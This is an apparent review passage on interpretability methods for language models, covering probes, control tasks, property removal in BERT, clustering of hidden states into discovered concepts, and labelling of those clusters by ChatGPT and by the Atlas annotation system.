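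They also criticised control tasks. The ideal solution to such a task is a look-up table, so a search for selective probes favours those that are bad at memorising, although memory is a large part of knowing a language. This matters for named entities, because no rule derives Babe Ruth's profession from his name. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions whether random labels rule out a contribution from the model, because hidden states identify words and the arbitrary label depends only on the word.

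The usual reply to the information argument is that the form of the information matters more than its quantity. A model's later layers begin by multiplying the vectors they receive by matrices, so a property that a linear rule can read is readily available to them. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" is worth studying and ask for a rigorous definition. Description length is a reasonable candidate, because it counts the examples or weights a probe needs. This reply is hard to avoid for hierarchies, because information about a parent is present whenever the child is decodable, and only its form remains to be tested.

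### Names that repeat between training and test

Some of a probe's success comes from overlap between the test and training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and counted the test items whose exact text also occurs in the training data with only one label. A look-up table would solve 70.5% of the entity items in OntoNotes and 86.9% of those in CoNLL-2003.

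Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the repeated items and compared BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with copies of both that had random weights. In 11 of the 17 datasets, including both entity sets, accuracy fell further for the random copies than for the trained models. Earlier studies had found worryingly similar accuracy for trained and random models, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute much of this similarity to the repeated items. Without those items, accuracy differed between trained and random models even with simple probes. This partly restores the case for using ordinary probes, provided that no name in the test data also occurs in the training data.

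### Random hypernyms and a score that barely moved

In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested a method related to probing that predicts many properties of a word at once. The properties come from feature norms, which are lists of what people say about a thing. One set, the McRae norms, covers 541 nouns and 2,526 features, and its features for "raven" include "bird", "animal" and "scavenger". The researchers predicted these features from BERT's word vectors before any context is added, and compared the ten highest-scoring features with the human list.

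The F1 score was 0.25, compared with 0.10 when each noun was given random features instead, with the number of features unchanged. Even predicting the norms from the norms themselves scored only 0.27. One reason is that 67% of the features belong to a single noun, so a method tested on unseen nouns cannot learn them. When differences in word length replaced people's ratings in another set of norms, the predictions still had a correlation above 0.7 with these meaningless numbers, about as high as with the real ratings.

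The test most relevant to semantic hierarchies replaced only the hypernyms, so a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building while its other features stayed the same. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method captures which words are similar, not which properties they have. But the small drop is hard to interpret. With ten predictions per noun and an average of 13.4 listed features, a score of 0.25 means about three correct predictions per noun, and the fall to 0.23 means losing about one correct prediction for every four nouns. The method may have found few of the real hypernyms to begin with, or it may have made up for their loss with other correct features. A separate score for hypernyms would have distinguished these cases. More generally, an average over many labels doesn't show how well a method does on the taxonomic ones.

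Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, repeat these results and describe the scores for random features as nearly the same as the real ones, but their own figures for the McRae norms are 0.10 against 0.25. The paper also reports a failed attempt to find is-a relations, such as between "Labradoodle" and "dog", in attention weights. By the middle layers, hidden states had drifted away from the vectors of their original tokens, and attention maps still looked linguistically plausible after the researchers shuffled the tokens' vectors. These findings are good reason to distrust such maps, but they don't show that hidden states no longer identify their words. A vector can move far from its starting point and still be easy for a probe to read, as the linear probes for entities in Llama-2 showed.

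### A control for parent concepts

Testing a probe for a hierarchy requires a control that leaves the child concepts intact and scrambles only their parents. For example, suppose the child concepts are baseball players, actors, cities and rivers. A linear probe learns to output +1 for people and −1 for places, while a control probe learns to output +1 for baseball players and cities and −1 for actors and rivers.

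In a hypothetical flat model, each kind of thing has its own direction and shares nothing with the others. In a hypothetical shared model, every person's hidden state also contains a vector p, and every place's contains a vector l. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Many probes would fit the four training concepts perfectly, so we assume training picks the one with the smallest weights. The outputs are then as follows.

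| | Flat model, real parents | Flat model, scrambled | Shared model, real parents | Shared model, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball players | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Actors | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cities | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rivers | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Physicists (not in training) | 0 | 0 | +⅔ | 0 |
| Mountains (not in training) | 0 | 0 | −⅔ | 0 |

Both groupings fit perfectly in both models, so accuracy on the four training concepts can't show whether a model has a parent concept. Selectivity is zero even in the shared model, which has the structure the researcher is looking for. The unseen concepts, physicists and mountains, distinguish the two models. In the shared model, the probe for the real parents puts a weight of ⅔ on p and ⅓ on each kind of person, and the weight on p carries over to physicists. In the flat model, the probe has no basis for classifying physicists.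 Therefore, only success on unseen kinds of person is evidence of a parent concept.

Fitting the real parents also takes smaller weights in the shared model, where the squared weights sum to 4/3, compared with 4 for the scrambled parents. In the flat model, both sums are 4. So with noisy data, the real grouping should be easier to learn in the shared model, and measuring description length could show this.

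A probe might recognise physicists only because people tend to have a first name and a surname. The unseen examples should therefore include people described without this cue, such as "the incumbent chairman", and places named after people, such as Washington. Four concepts are also too few for a real study, because they allow only two scrambled groupings. Four kinds of person and four kinds of place would allow 34.

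*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also tailors its controls to its data, following the same logic as scrambling parents while keeping the children. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when the researchers patch it into another run. Since states from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

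### Is BERT's knowledge of hypernyms systematic?

Probing results can also be checked against the model's own completions. According to *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023), a 2020 study by Ettinger found that BERT reliably fills the gap in sentences that call for a noun's hypernym. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such answers reflect systematic knowledge. If they do, BERT should, for example, complete "A robin is a ..." with "bird" and "Robins are ..." with "birds". The study found that success on the standard hypernym test did not come with a systematic grasp of the relation. This agrees with the result of its word-pair probe, which fell close to chance on unseen words.

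In *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, Hanna and Mareček prompted BERT for hypernyms and got accuracies of up to 57% on a test where every correct answer was one BERT could produce. According to Cao and colleagues, probes in a 2021 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček accurately predicted a word's depth in WordNet, and the distance between two words, from only about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors. So a good deal of taxonomic structure may be decodable from a model that applies it unevenly.

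### Probe scores and behaviour across models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for such a gap in grammar. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the hidden states of 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. They then tested whether models with better probe scores also did better on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

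Over the whole benchmark, none of the three probes was a statistically significant predictor of the models' accuracy. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" showed a significant relationship. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity rather than grammar predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Four difficult test sets were also checked sentence by sentence. In three of them, for most models, either the probe found the decisive grammatical link but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the reverse, in about 40 to 60% of cases.

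*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these probes do far better than a baseline that uses only the distance between words, although a misleading noun right next to the verb can cause errors. A weak relation could also go unnoticed among only 32 models. Agarwal and colleagues studied grammar and did not intervene on any hidden states, so this work doesn't show that models don't use their taxonomic information. But the findings do suggest testing whether models with a better "athlete" probe also give better answers about who is an athlete.

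### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property. If it does, removing the property should harm the model's predictions. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's hidden states, then removed the directions the probe used by projecting the hidden states onto the space where its output is always zero. A new probe would often find the property in other directions, so they repeated both steps until probes did no better than guessing the most common label.

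Removing directions can itself harm BERT's predictions. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions and compared how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT's accuracy was so high before any removal because the word was left unmasked in its input.

| | Fine part of speech | Entity type | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 89.5 | 93.5 | 85.1 |
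| Accuracy of guessing the most common label | 13.2 | 86.1 | 59.3 |
| Directions removed, of 768 | 585 | 133 | 36 |
| Word prediction before removal | 94.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| After removing the property | 12.3 | 83.1 | 94.2 |
| After removing random directions | 56.5 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six is a small number for such a comparison. The main result is that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can decode, at least at the layer in question.

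Entity types did matter, since removing them caused a drop of 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for removing random directions. The gap remained when BERT had to predict a hidden word. But about 86% of the tokens were not part of any name, so much of the drop may come from erasing the difference between names and other words. It is unclear how much BERT relied on differences between types of names, such as people and cities.

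Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found a weakness in the removal method when they repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of the properties, removing random directions this time hurt BERT more than removing the property did. This is unsurprising for fine part of speech, where the method deleted 765 of 768 directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, so it deleted only 45. Removing part of speech this way lowered word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while removing random directions left it at 93.9%, which supports the original conclusion about part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test for entity types, but the original result for these is less likely to be affected because the method removed far fewer directions.

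A removal experiment on "athlete" could show that a model uses the concept, but not whether the model connects it with "baseball player". Probing later layers might help answer that. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above recovered it to within about 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. If "athlete" reappeared in the same way after a removal that left "baseball player" in place, the model might have derived "athlete" from "baseball player". It might also have rebuilt "athlete" from traces that a linear method cannot remove, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with "baseball player" removed as well.

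## Concepts found by clustering hidden states, 2020 to 2022

Probes and experiments that remove a property can only test concepts that someone chose beforehand. If a model's hidden states separate athletes by a distinction that no corpus labels, neither method will find it. From 2020, researchers also worked in the opposite order, first grouping hidden states by similarity and then asking what the members of each group had in common. A group named in this way is a discovered concept, which the original papers call a "latent concept" or "encoded concept". The approach also seemed to offer a hierarchy that no annotator had put there, because the clustering method in the best-known of these studies joins its groups into a tree.

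### A yes-or-no probe with hidden subclasses

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, combined probing with clustering. They gave a probe one broad question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, and made it answer through subclasses for which they supplied no labels. An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes σ(w·h), where σ turns any number into a probability. Their method, latent subclass learning, computes

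P(entity) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·h)) = Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·h) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·h))

Here h is the output of the small edge-probing network for the phrase, and w₁ to w₃₂ are weight vectors, one per subclass. The probe classifies the phrase as an entity if any subclass has a high score, and assigns it to the subclass with the highest score. The training labels only distinguish entities from other noun phrases, so a subclass of phrases that name people must come from the model's vectors, not the labels.

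By design, the formula makes the parent detector a list of child detectors, but the probe worked almost as well with only one child. With BERT-large, a version that put every entity into a single subclass was still 93% accurate on the yes-or-no question. To get more subclasses, Michael and colleagues added two penalties, one for using the subclasses unevenly across a batch of examples and one for dividing a single example between several subclasses. Together they raised the effective number of subclasses from 2.9 to 7.0 but lowered accuracy from 96% to 88%.

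The researchers then compared the subclasses with the entity types of OntoNotes. For each phrase, precision is the share of its subclass that has the same type, and recall is the share of its type that is in the same subclass. The table shows the F1 scores.

| | Date | Percentage | Organization | Person | Event | Law | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
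| ELMo | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

People formed a clear group in ELMo, while BERT's subclasses mixed them with places and nationalities. Both models separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones, and grouped the small ones with ordinals such as "third". OntoNotes instead separates cardinals from ordinals. Over all types, both models had an F1 of 0.50. BERT's context-free vectors scored 0.26, barely above the 0.23 for putting everything into one group.

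Edge probing had predicted the same entity types from BERT-large far more accurately, so the weak result for people does not mean that BERT lacks the information, only that the distinction is not among the most prominent in its vectors. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokenizer may be partly responsible, because it splits rare words such as names into fragments. They describe positive results from their test as strong evidence and negative results as weak evidence.

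The number of subclasses is hard to interpret by itself. On a coreference task, in which all positive examples have the same label, the probe used the equivalent of about 14 to 16 subclasses. With context-free vectors and the same penalties, it used the equivalent of only 1.6. The extra subclasses therefore reflect something in the contextual vectors, but identifying it would require finer labels.

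### How BERT ConceptNet was made

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the hidden states directly instead of asking the yes-or-no question. They built their dataset, BERT ConceptNet, in five steps.

1. They drew 250,000 random sentences, about five million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news.
2. They dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens.
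3. They ran the sentences through BERT-base and saved the hidden state of each remaining token at every layer, averaging over the fragments of split words.
4. At each layer, they started with every token as its own cluster and kept merging the two clusters whose merger added least to the variance within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters.
5. Three annotators judged 279 random clusters from the last layer, with the original sentences in view.

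The merging rule in the fourth step is Ward's criterion. The cost of merging clusters A and B is

cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖²

where |A| is the number of tokens in A. Size therefore matters as well as similarity. At the same distance, merging two clusters of 200 tokens costs about a hundred times as much as adding a single token to one of them.

The annotators judged whether each cluster was meaningful, for lexical, grammatical or semantic reasons, and whether it would form a meaningful group with its sibling, the cluster the algorithm would merge it with next. For each yes, they wrote a label as a path, such as semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey. A cluster could have several labels. For example, a cluster of the first names of German footballers at the start of sentences would get four, for the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the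 sentence.

### What the annotators found

The annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) meaningful. Only 187 clusters had a sibling to judge, and in 142 of these cases (76%) the merged group was also meaningful. The annotators could distinguish two sibling clusters of decimal numbers only by reading the sentences, which showed that one cluster contained percentages and the other sums of money. Other clusters separated land animals from sea animals. Of the 174 resulting labels, 152 are semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic.

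Agreement was reasonable, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which the annotators' own answers had shaped, so agreement among the annotators themselves was probably lower.

Dalvi and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with person names, which BERT's clusters divide into groups such as baseball players and soccer players. This is close to the path from Babe Ruth's profession to "person", but most of the path comes from the annotators, who were instructed to keep to a hierarchy when naming clusters. Their published list has no label for athletes. It puts baseball under sport and sport under entertainment, while "person" is in a separate branch under "named entity". Baseball players are not a kind of entertainment, so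 the entertainment branch is a hierarchy of topics rather than of is-a relations.

Hand labelling covered little more than a quarter of one layer, a limit that Transformers Concept-Net later avoided by having a language model write the labels. Dalvi and colleagues enlarged their dataset by using a logistic regression classifier to assign tokens from two million more sentences to the annotated clusters. They kept only assignments with a probability of at least 0.97. This produced 997,195 labelled tokens, which they used, for example, to rank neurons. Because the labels come from BERT's own last layer, a probe that predicts them accurately from that layer mostly confirms how the dataset was made.

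### Clusters that follow stereotypes

One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", although the sentences did not show that the workers were women. Another cluster, of names from the Arab region, included the footballer Musa. His name appears in a match report beside Dzagoev, Schennikov and Akinfeev, so he is probably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played for CSKA Moscow. QCRI's *What is this Dataset?*, the dataset's web page, includes a sentence about someone called Alam who criticises the government, with "Alam" labelled as a Muslim name.

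In each case the cluster reflects what a word suggests rather than what the sentence says about the person. This is a problem for any hierarchy built on such clusters. If the housekeepers and nannies were merged with a cluster of female relatives, an annotator might well accept the result and label it "women", even though some housekeepers are men.

Dalvi and colleagues warn that a model for loan applications should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. Their clusters show that BERT's hidden states encode this background, but they do not show that a decision would depend on it.

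### Clusters compared with standard tag sets

Dalvi and colleagues checked the clusters against existing tag sets so they could compare layers without annotating all of them. They counted a cluster as aligned with a tag if at least 90% of its tokens had that tag.

| Tag set | Aligned clusters in the last layer, of 1,000 | Layers with the most matches |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 | middle and higher |
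| Capitalisation | 229 | higher |
| Semantic tags | 96 | middle and higher |
| Grammatical categories (CCG) | 87 | middle and higher |
| Phrase type | 63 | middle and higher |
| WordNet classes | 39 | lowest |
| First word of the sentence | 35 | last |
| Shared letter sequences | 20 | lowest |
| Psychological word lists (LIWC) | 15 | lowest |
| Suffixes | 5 | lower middle |

Clusters in the lower layers mostly reflect spelling and the general meaning of words, while those in the higher layers mostly reflect grammar and names. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) attributes the decline in WordNet matches at higher layers to the fact that a word's WordNet class is the same in every sentence. Such labels suit the embedding layer, where vectors don't depend on context either. These studies also use only a few dozen broad WordNet classes,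 such as person and food, so a match doesn't show whether the clusters follow WordNet's hierarchy. Only 39 last-layer clusters matched one of these classes, but most of the labels that annotators wrote for that layer were semantic. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the higher layers lose semantic information, and the standard tag sets evidently miss much of what people can recognise in the clusters.

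Sajjad and colleagues applied the same method to seven models. Averaged over layers, between 43.6% (XLNet) and 72.4% (XLM-RoBERTa) of clusters aligned with at least one tag. The two multilingual models scored highest, mainly because their tokenizers cut words into smaller pieces, which produces many clusters of words that share only a sequence of letters. WordNet classes matched 11 to 21% of clusters, depending on the model. Many unmatched clusters combined several tags, such as one that mixed country names with the adjectives derived from them.

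A cluster meets the 90% rule if at least 90% of its members have a given tag, even if they make up only a small part of that tag. The formula printed by Sajjad and colleagues divides by the size of the tag, but their examples only work if it divides by the size of the cluster. A cluster of baseball players would align with "athlete", "person" and "noun", so broad tags have an advantage, and merging tags can never lower the score. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of aligned clusters rose from 30% to 50%, and they concluded that BERT had learned the coarser classes. Sajjad and colleagues found a rise from 13% to 42% for the same model, averaged over its layers. A fair test would also merge the tags into nine random groups and compare the two increases.

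### A tree from any data

Agglomerative clustering methods build clusters by repeated merging, so they return a tree for any data. Suppose four words lie on a line at positions 0, 0.9, 2 and 2.9. Ward's criterion pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then joins the pairs into a two-level hierarchy. If the second and fourth words move to 1.1 and 3.1, it pairs the two middle words instead. The words are almost evenly spaced in both cases, and neither tree reflects any real grouping.

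*Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) stresses, as statisticians often have, that getting a tree does not mean the data contain nested groups. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, add that the algorithm merges the closest pair of clusters at each step and never undoes a merger, so small changes in the data can produce different clusters.

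The tree in BERT ConceptNet is therefore not evidence of hierarchy until someone checks its mergers, so the annotators' second question is the important one. Whether 76% is a high rate depends on how often the annotators would have accepted two clusters that were not siblings, which Dalvi and colleagues did not test. Their alignment figures allow a rough estimate. Half of the clusters align with one of the nine coarse parts of speech, so at most a quarter of random pairs would share one. Pairs that both align on capitalisation would add at most about five percentage points. Unless the annotators applied a much looser standard than the 90% rule, they would have accepted random pairs far less often than siblings.

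A stricter baseline would pair each cluster with a close neighbour from another branch. If annotators accepted these pairs as often as sibling pairs, it would mean related clusters lie near each other but do not form branches. This is quite possible in a space where similarity changes gradually.

The 76% also combines two different outcomes. Some mergers join two distinct concepts into a broader one, as in Dalvi and colleagues' example of American and British rock bands. But an algorithm that has to produce 1,000 clusters may also split a single concept in two, and merging those clusters only rejoins the halves. Annotators would answer yes in both cases. A separate count of the mergers that needed a broader name than either part would have helped.

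The annotators also did not judge any merger above the first, so the upper levels of a path such as "entertainment > sport > ice hockey" rest on the annotators' own sense of how topics are organised. About a third of the clusters had no sibling to judge, presumably because the algorithm would next have merged them with a group of several clusters. Merging clusters at random would leave about the same proportion without a sibling, so the shape of the tree is not evidence of a semantic hierarchy either.

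In *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014) test a merger in such a tree by fitting a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to all the points below it. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from that cloud, cluster each with the same algorithm, and count how often the simulated data split at least as cleanly as the real data. The test starts at the top of the tree and goes below a merger only if its two parts are significantly distinct. They developed it for Ward's criterion with squared Euclidean distance, the combination Dalvi and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues instead add a little randomness to the choice of each merger, which lets them compute a valid p-value even though the same data produced the clusters.

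Neither test would establish that two sibling clusters of hidden states form a parent concept. The 210,000 tokens include up to ten occurrences of each word, whose vectors tend to be similar, so repeated words alone may keep a branch from looking like one cloud. Both tests also check whether two siblings differ from each other, but a parent concept also requires that they have more in common with each other than with clusters elsewhere. Clustering a second sample of sentences and counting how many sibling pairs reappear would be a more direct test. Sajjad and colleagues clustered a second sample and found similar trends across layers, but they did not compare the trees.

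### The number of clusters and the choice of words

Researchers must also choose where to cut the tree, which sets the number of clusters. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods. For the elbow method, they looked for a point beyond which extra clusters bring little improvement, but found none. The silhouette score, which compares a token's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, was best at ten clusters. After trying values from 200 to 1,600, they chose 1,000 as a compromise between very large and very small clusters. Small clusters inflate alignment because a cluster that holds only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective".

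With 600 clusters, the trends across layers stayed much the same. Conclusions about hierarchy depend more on the number of clusters, because it determines which groups count as concepts and which of them are siblings. The silhouette result also suggests that the 1,000 clusters are not well separated, and that many of their boundaries may run through regions where the hidden states change gradually.

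The frequency filter also has a large effect. Dalvi and colleagues kept words that occurred two to ten times, whereas Sajjad and colleagues kept words that occurred at least ten times and used ten occurrences of each. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of clustering with a minimum of five occurrences, up to 20 contexts per word and only 400 clusters. When Sajjad and colleagues tried the two-to-ten range on their second sample, they got many more proper nouns, so the many clusters of names in BERT ConceptNet may be partly due to the filter. In five million tokens of news, words like "player" and "person" almost certainly occur more than ten times, so the two-to-ten filter also removed the usual names of the parent concepts.

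Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, measured how filtering words affected the clusters found in Llama-2 7B. Dropping words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times halved the data and reduced the share of part-of-speech tags that at least one cluster matched from 55.6% to 28.9%.

Ward clustering needs memory that grows with the square of the number of tokens, reaching about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors. Dalvi and colleagues needed a filter for this reason, and Hawasly and colleagues also tried K-means, which assigns each token to the nearest of K centres, recomputes the centres and repeats. They compared the two methods on 245,000 tokens from a BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging. With K-means, 60.2% of clusters matched a tag, compared with 47.8% for Ward clustering. Fine-tuning had raised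 the match in the upper layers. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) studied this kind of effect with a similar alignment method. K-means builds no tree, so clusters can match human categories well without forming a hierarchy.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that assigns each hidden state to the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors. The method processed 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while hierarchical clustering failed beyond 200,000. To test whether models use the concepts, Yu and colleagues removed the assigned concept's direction from the hidden state that determines the answer. On three text classification tasks, this changed a fine-tuned RoBERTa's confidence by 0.47 to 0.73, but Llama-2's by only 0.03 to 0.12. The learned list, like the output of K-means,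 has no parent or child concepts, so these experiments test only single concepts.

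## Language models as annotators of concepts, from 2023

Hand labelling had limited BERT ConceptNet to fewer than 300 clusters from a single layer. *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) used ChatGPT instead to label 39,000 clusters from BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa. The resulting dataset is called Transformers Concept-Net.

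### Transformers Concept-Net

The clusters came from Ward's method, as in BERT ConceptNet, but with 600 per layer. For each cluster, ChatGPT received a list of words and an instruction to give them a short descriptive label. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no example labels. It also left out the sentences the words came from, to save money.

Three annotators then judged ChatGPT's labels for 269 of the clusters in BERT ConceptNet. They saw each cluster's words and some of the sentences.

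| Question | Majority answers | Agreement (Fleiss kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If acceptable, is it precise? | 181 yes, 60 no | 0.34 |
| How does it compare with the human label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

Of all the labels, 90.7% were acceptable, and 75.1% of the acceptable labels were precise. Labels that were both acceptable and precise made up 67% of the total. 75.5% of all labels were at least as good as the human ones.

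The annotators agreed least about precision, which matters most for a hierarchy. "Names of athletes" would be an acceptable but imprecise label for a cluster of baseball players, because it names the parent instead of the child. Another weakness is that annotators could easily tell the human labels from ChatGPT's. The human labels were paths such as SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey, while ChatGPT wrote phrases such as "Terms related to ice hockey", which annotators may have preferred because they are easier to read.

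### What a list of words leaves out

Mousi and colleagues examined the 58 clusters for which the human label was better. In ten cases, a content filter had blocked the request, for example for a cluster of words about crime and assault. In eight others, the words shared a form rather than a topic. ChatGPT labelled one such cluster, of third-person singular verbs, "Actions/Events in News Articles".

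Of the remaining 40 labels, 11 improved when the prompt included ten example sentences. The label for a cluster of cricket scores, for instance, changed from "Numerical Data" to "Cricket Scores". Without the sentences, ChatGPT had also labeled clusters of percentages, sums of money and baseball scores "Numerical values".

ChatGPT gave semantic labels to 85.5% of the clusters and lexical labels, which describe features such as hyphens or capital letters, to 1.1%. Human annotators gave semantic labels to 68.4% and lexical labels to 16.7%. Relying on ChatGPT's labels would therefore lead researchers to overestimate how much of BERT's last layer reflects meaning. A prompt that asked for a shared sequence of letters corrected all the labelling errors in the lexical clusters, but researchers have to know which clusters need it.

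### Probes for narrow concepts

With these labels, researchers can train probes for concepts that no annotated corpus contains. Mousi and colleagues trained yes-or-no linear probes for clusters from BERT's last layer, and trained probes for the same concepts on the other four models. Some of the results were:

| Concept | BERT accuracy | BERT selectivity | XLNet accuracy | XLNet selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
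| Tennis players' names | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Spanish male names | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Cities and universities in the southeastern US | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Sports commentary terms | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

BERT's high scores are partly circular, as they are with BERT ConceptNet. XLNet's scores are better evidence that a concept can be decoded from more than one model. But for sports commentary terms, XLNet's probe scored barely higher than a control with arbitrary labels.

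The probes may also have memorised words. The cluster of southeastern cities and universities contains 175 occurrences of only 21 different words. Unless Mousi and colleagues kept all occurrences of a word on the same side of the train-test split, most test words had probably appeared in training. In BERT, the control probe for this cluster reached 0.85 accuracy.

### Names for clusters that people found meaningless

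The annotators of BERT ConceptNet found 26 of the 269 clusters uninterpretable. According to Mousi and colleagues, ChatGPT labelled 21 of these accurately, with labels such as "Motorsport Terminology", "US State Abbreviations" and "Education-related terms".

Some of these labels are probably real discoveries. An annotator who doesn't follow motor racing could easily miss a list of racing terms, and anyone can check whether a list consists of state abbreviations. But a vague label such as "Education-related terms" fits many lists, and people find a pattern more easily once they have read a name for it. A useful control, which Mousi and colleagues did not try, would be to have ChatGPT label random word lists and count how many of those labels people accept. ChatGPT didn't always give a theme, though, and labelled one cluster "Adjectives with no clear category or theme".

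Labels can also change when a model repeats the task. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used a Gemini model to interpret the latents of a sparse autoencoder three times, each time from the ten texts that activated each latent most. The aim was to identify artifacts, meaning latents that respond to formatting or traces of anonymisation and are unrelated to mortality. Of the latents that the model labelled as artifacts at least once, only 44 to 51% received that label in all three runs. Mousi and colleagues used a setting that makes ChatGPT's output repeatable, but the repeated label could still be one of several to which the model assigns about the same probability.

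### Labels without a path

A program can find the parent of a label such as SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey by deleting the last part, but the label "Terms related to ice hockey" doesn't specify a parent. In BERT's third layer, one cluster is labeled "Animals" and another "Animal names". The labels don't show whether one concept contains the other, the algorithm split a single concept, or the clusters differ in some other way. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, 14 of 17 number clusters had labels that meant little more than "numbers".

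ChatGPT labelled each cluster separately, so it had no information about how a cluster differed from its siblings. When Mousi and colleagues compared the neurons of broad and narrow concepts, they had to group the labels under parent concepts themselves. They could have used the clustering tree to also give ChatGPT pairs of sibling clusters and ask whether each pair needed a broader name.

### Atlas: concepts before the model

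Transformers Concept-Net starts from a model's hidden states and adds names afterwards. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs instead labelled a text corpus with concepts first, then trained a model, Steerling-8B, to make its predictions partly through those concepts. Their three-stage annotation system, Atlas, has 33,732 labels and covers 1.5 trillion tokens.

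1. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters read 6.6 million documents, divided into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. It gave every chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "video-games" and "shiny-mechanics" for a passage about Pokémon. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. K-means grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model rated their coherence, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings. The model named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates until about 33,600 concepts remained. They added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics related to AI alignment.
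3. A smaller model learned to predict the labels directly from text. It converts a chunk into a vector and scores each content concept by the inner product with that concept's own vector. It then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the corpus.

The smaller model's training data had only positive labels. A chunk about Babe Ruth might be labeled for baseball but not for athletes, although both apply. Choi and colleagues had faced the same problem with missing general types. Madsen and colleagues used a training loss that treats a missing label as unknown and discourages overconfident predictions for unlabeled concepts.

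A language model checked the predictions by rating how clearly each concept was present in a chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means moderately present. The ratings averaged 2.94 on new text, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived from tags. The same Mistral model had written the tags and names, so it may have missed its own typical errors. However, people rated small samples from the first two stages about 0.4 points higher than the model did, so its ratings were probably not too high.

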